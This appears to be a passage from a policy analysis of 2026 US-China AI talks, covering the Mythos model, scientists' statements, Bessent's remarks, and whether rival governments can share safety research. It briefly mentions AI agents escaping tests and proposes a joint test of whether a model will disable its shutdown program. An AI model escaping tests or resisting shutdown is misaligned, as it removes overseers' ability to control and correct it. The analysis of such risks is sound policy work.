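The scientists who met in London in April 2026 warned in their statement that non-state actors would soon gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. In May, after the Beijing summit, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Someone who knew only these two statements might conclude that the scientists had influenced Bessent.

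The order of events allows for this, but does not make it likely:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts access to it |
| 17–19 April | IDAIS participants meet in London |
| 7 May | A reporter asks the Chinese government about plans for official AI talks |
| 13–15 May | Trump visits Beijing; Bessent then speaks about non-state actors |
| 19 May | China announces the intergovernmental dialogue |

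The London statement's exact publication date is uncertain. If it appeared in April or early May, Bessent or his staff could have read it before the summit. If it appeared later, he could have learned its contents by then only from a participant or an early copy.

The shared phrase "non-state actors" is weak evidence of a link between the London statement and Bessent's remarks, because it has been a standard term in diplomacy for decades, especially in discussions of terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Bessent's remarks include neither of the London statement's distinctive demands, which were for a legal agreement on delaying dangerous releases and for companies to screen DNA orders. His concern was also slightly different. He wanted to keep powerful models away from such groups, while the scientists also worried about what these groups might do with models that anyone can download.

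The London meeting has no documented link to Bessent either. Tsinghua University's accounts of the meeting do not mention officials, and no IDAIS participant is known to have briefed the Treasury.

The announcement of Mythos better explains both texts. It came ten days before the London meeting and more than a month before Bessent's remarks, and it gave the scientists and the officials a concrete reason to worry about AI-enabled hacking. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's trip.

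The scientists' proposal to give trusted defenders a model first may have come from Anthropic, which had just begun doing this through Project Glasswing. The project gave selected organisations access to Mythos and later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries.

The organisers probably chose misuse as the subject of the London meeting before 7 April, because a gathering of senior scientists takes months to arrange. The scientists would therefore probably have discussed hacking without Mythos, though Mythos may explain why they thought it so urgent. Bessent may also have been worried about terrorists before Mythos. But he would probably have made his May remarks even without the London meeting.

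### What moved Washington?

Anthropic's Mythos model did more to change the American position than any statement by scientists. MacCarthy and Schonander call its announcement the turning point in the effort to restart the talks. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* calls the model an apparent "gamechanger" for an administration that was by then considering government review of new models. Anthropic did not need to lobby for talks with China to have this effect, because it had shown officials what its model could do.

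Chinese experts had asked for official talks before April, but their appeals had not been enough to get Washington to act. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the governments to revive their dialogue. In February, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

Alarm over Mythos explains why American officials wanted to do something about AI, but not why they chose to talk to China. In June the government also ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' use of its most advanced models, and in November the Commerce Department tightened controls on AI chips. The talks came about in large part because Trump and Xi planned to meet up to four times in 2026 and both needed results to announce. Bessent already had a working relationship with the Chinese negotiators, so adding AI to the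 agenda was easy.

Outside experts may have influenced the content of the talks more than the decision to hold them. In May Xiao suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI systems. In July MacCarthy and Schonander proposed that the governments share best practices for testing models before release, and in November Bessent promised an exchange in very similar terms. The resemblance is limited evidence of their influence, because Bessent had already used the phrase "best practices" in May, and MacCarthy and Schonander, who quoted him, may have taken it from him.

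The best-known escapes of AI agents from tests took place in July and August, after the decision to resume talks, so these incidents cannot explain it. They may have added urgency to the plan for an incident channel that Bessent presented in September, but the idea for the channel already existed in May.

Scientists' influence is easier to see on the Chinese side. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, published an essay on relations with the United States. It cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, to argue that managing AI risks had become a global problem, and gave Mythos as an example. The essay shows that Chinese policy advisers drew on the report, but not that China's leaders read the report or changed their minds because of it.

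Trump's view of AI risk seems to have changed little during these months. He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and at the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails. His government accepted new ways of communicating with China but rejected rules that might slow American companies. In Johnston's terms, this looks more like adaptation than learning.

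### Beijing and the calls for a slowdown

Beijing has responded to the idea of a slowdown by calling for safer development. In the May announcement, Guo said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance" of AI. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and for both sides to "check brakes before setting off", which implies that development will go ahead. In Shenzhen, Xi again asked for human control of AI, but reports of the meeting do not mention a proposal to develop it more slowly.

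Chinese commentators also suspected American motives. According to Asia Times, state media and other commentators claimed before the Washington summit that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Cuihong Cai, a scholar at Fudan University, was more open to cooperation and listed loss of control among the subjects to discuss. But she insisted that China would not accept rules the United States had written alone.

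American policy gave them reasons for suspicion. The Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the restrictions to strain relations. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a pause if its rival plans to use it to stay ahead.

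Trump argued the opposite, that slowing down would help China catch up. Both positions could change if each government could verify that the other had slowed down, but no method for doing this is ready.

Leading Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government on restricting superintelligence. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the October 2025 call to prohibit its development until it is safe. A year later, the Chinese government was not known to have adopted the demand in any official text.

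### Can rivals share safety research?

Some security experts object that technical exchanges with China could do more harm than good, by helping a rival or revealing too much, as Guest and Williams warned. The US government classifies the benchmark it uses to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities because, according to Asia Society, officials worry that publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American methods of attack and defence.

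Testing a rival's model carries further risks. A visiting expert might copy some of the model's abilities by training another system on its answers, a method called distillation. American officials have accused Chinese developers of distillation. When a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Chinese institutions could have used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, but also to find weaknesses in other people's.

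Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues replied to the security objection in their 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They argued that the risk depends on the kind of research. For each area, they asked whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to cause harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable subjects for cooperation.

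A protocol is a procedure, such as the steps for testing a model or reporting an accident, and experts can often discuss one without discussing their own systems. For example, American and Chinese researchers could jointly write the instructions and scoring rules for a test of whether a model will disable the program meant to shut it down. Each country would then test its own models at home and publish only the number of failures, so neither would have to reveal how it had built its models.

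Under this arrangement, a country could lie about its results. Verification is meant to solve that problem by confirming a claim without exposing the secrets behind it. Rivals have a particular reason to develop such methods together, because neither would trust a device or program the other had designed alone. But verification could still reveal some secrets, and engineers would have to show how much. The paper's argument supports judging each project separately, but it does not prove that any particular exchange is safe.

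Weapons of mass destruction may be an easier subject than hacking because neither government wants terrorists to obtain a biological or nuclear weapon. Since April 2024, American nuclear laboratories have secretly tested whether Anthropic's models can help people build nuclear or radiological weapons. They also worked with the company on a filter that detects dangerous requests, and the method is being made available to other developers, according to Asia Society. The project shows that experts can share a safeguard without publishing the weapons knowledge behind it, although so far they have not shared it with a rival government.

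Cyberattacks are a more sensitive subject because American officials accuse China of hacking critical infrastructure, and each country keeps software weaknesses secret for its own use. But the two governments returned to official talks because of the danger of hacking.

Commentators disagree about whether the governments should bargain over limits on AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development, along with modest limits on American systems. MacCarthy and Schonander think there is too little trust for this. They prefer what Sheehan calls "parallel" action, in which each country learns from the other's methods and adopts safeguards for its own reasons, as both did with human control of nuclear weapons.

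Parallel action avoids disputes over who has conceded more, but it can achieve only what each government is already willing to do. China might improve the security of its open-weight models because a safer product would win more customers. But it would have little reason to stop releasing these models, even if American experts thought the danger justified stopping, because the models help Chinese companies spread their technology abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave any demand for such restrictions out of the talks.
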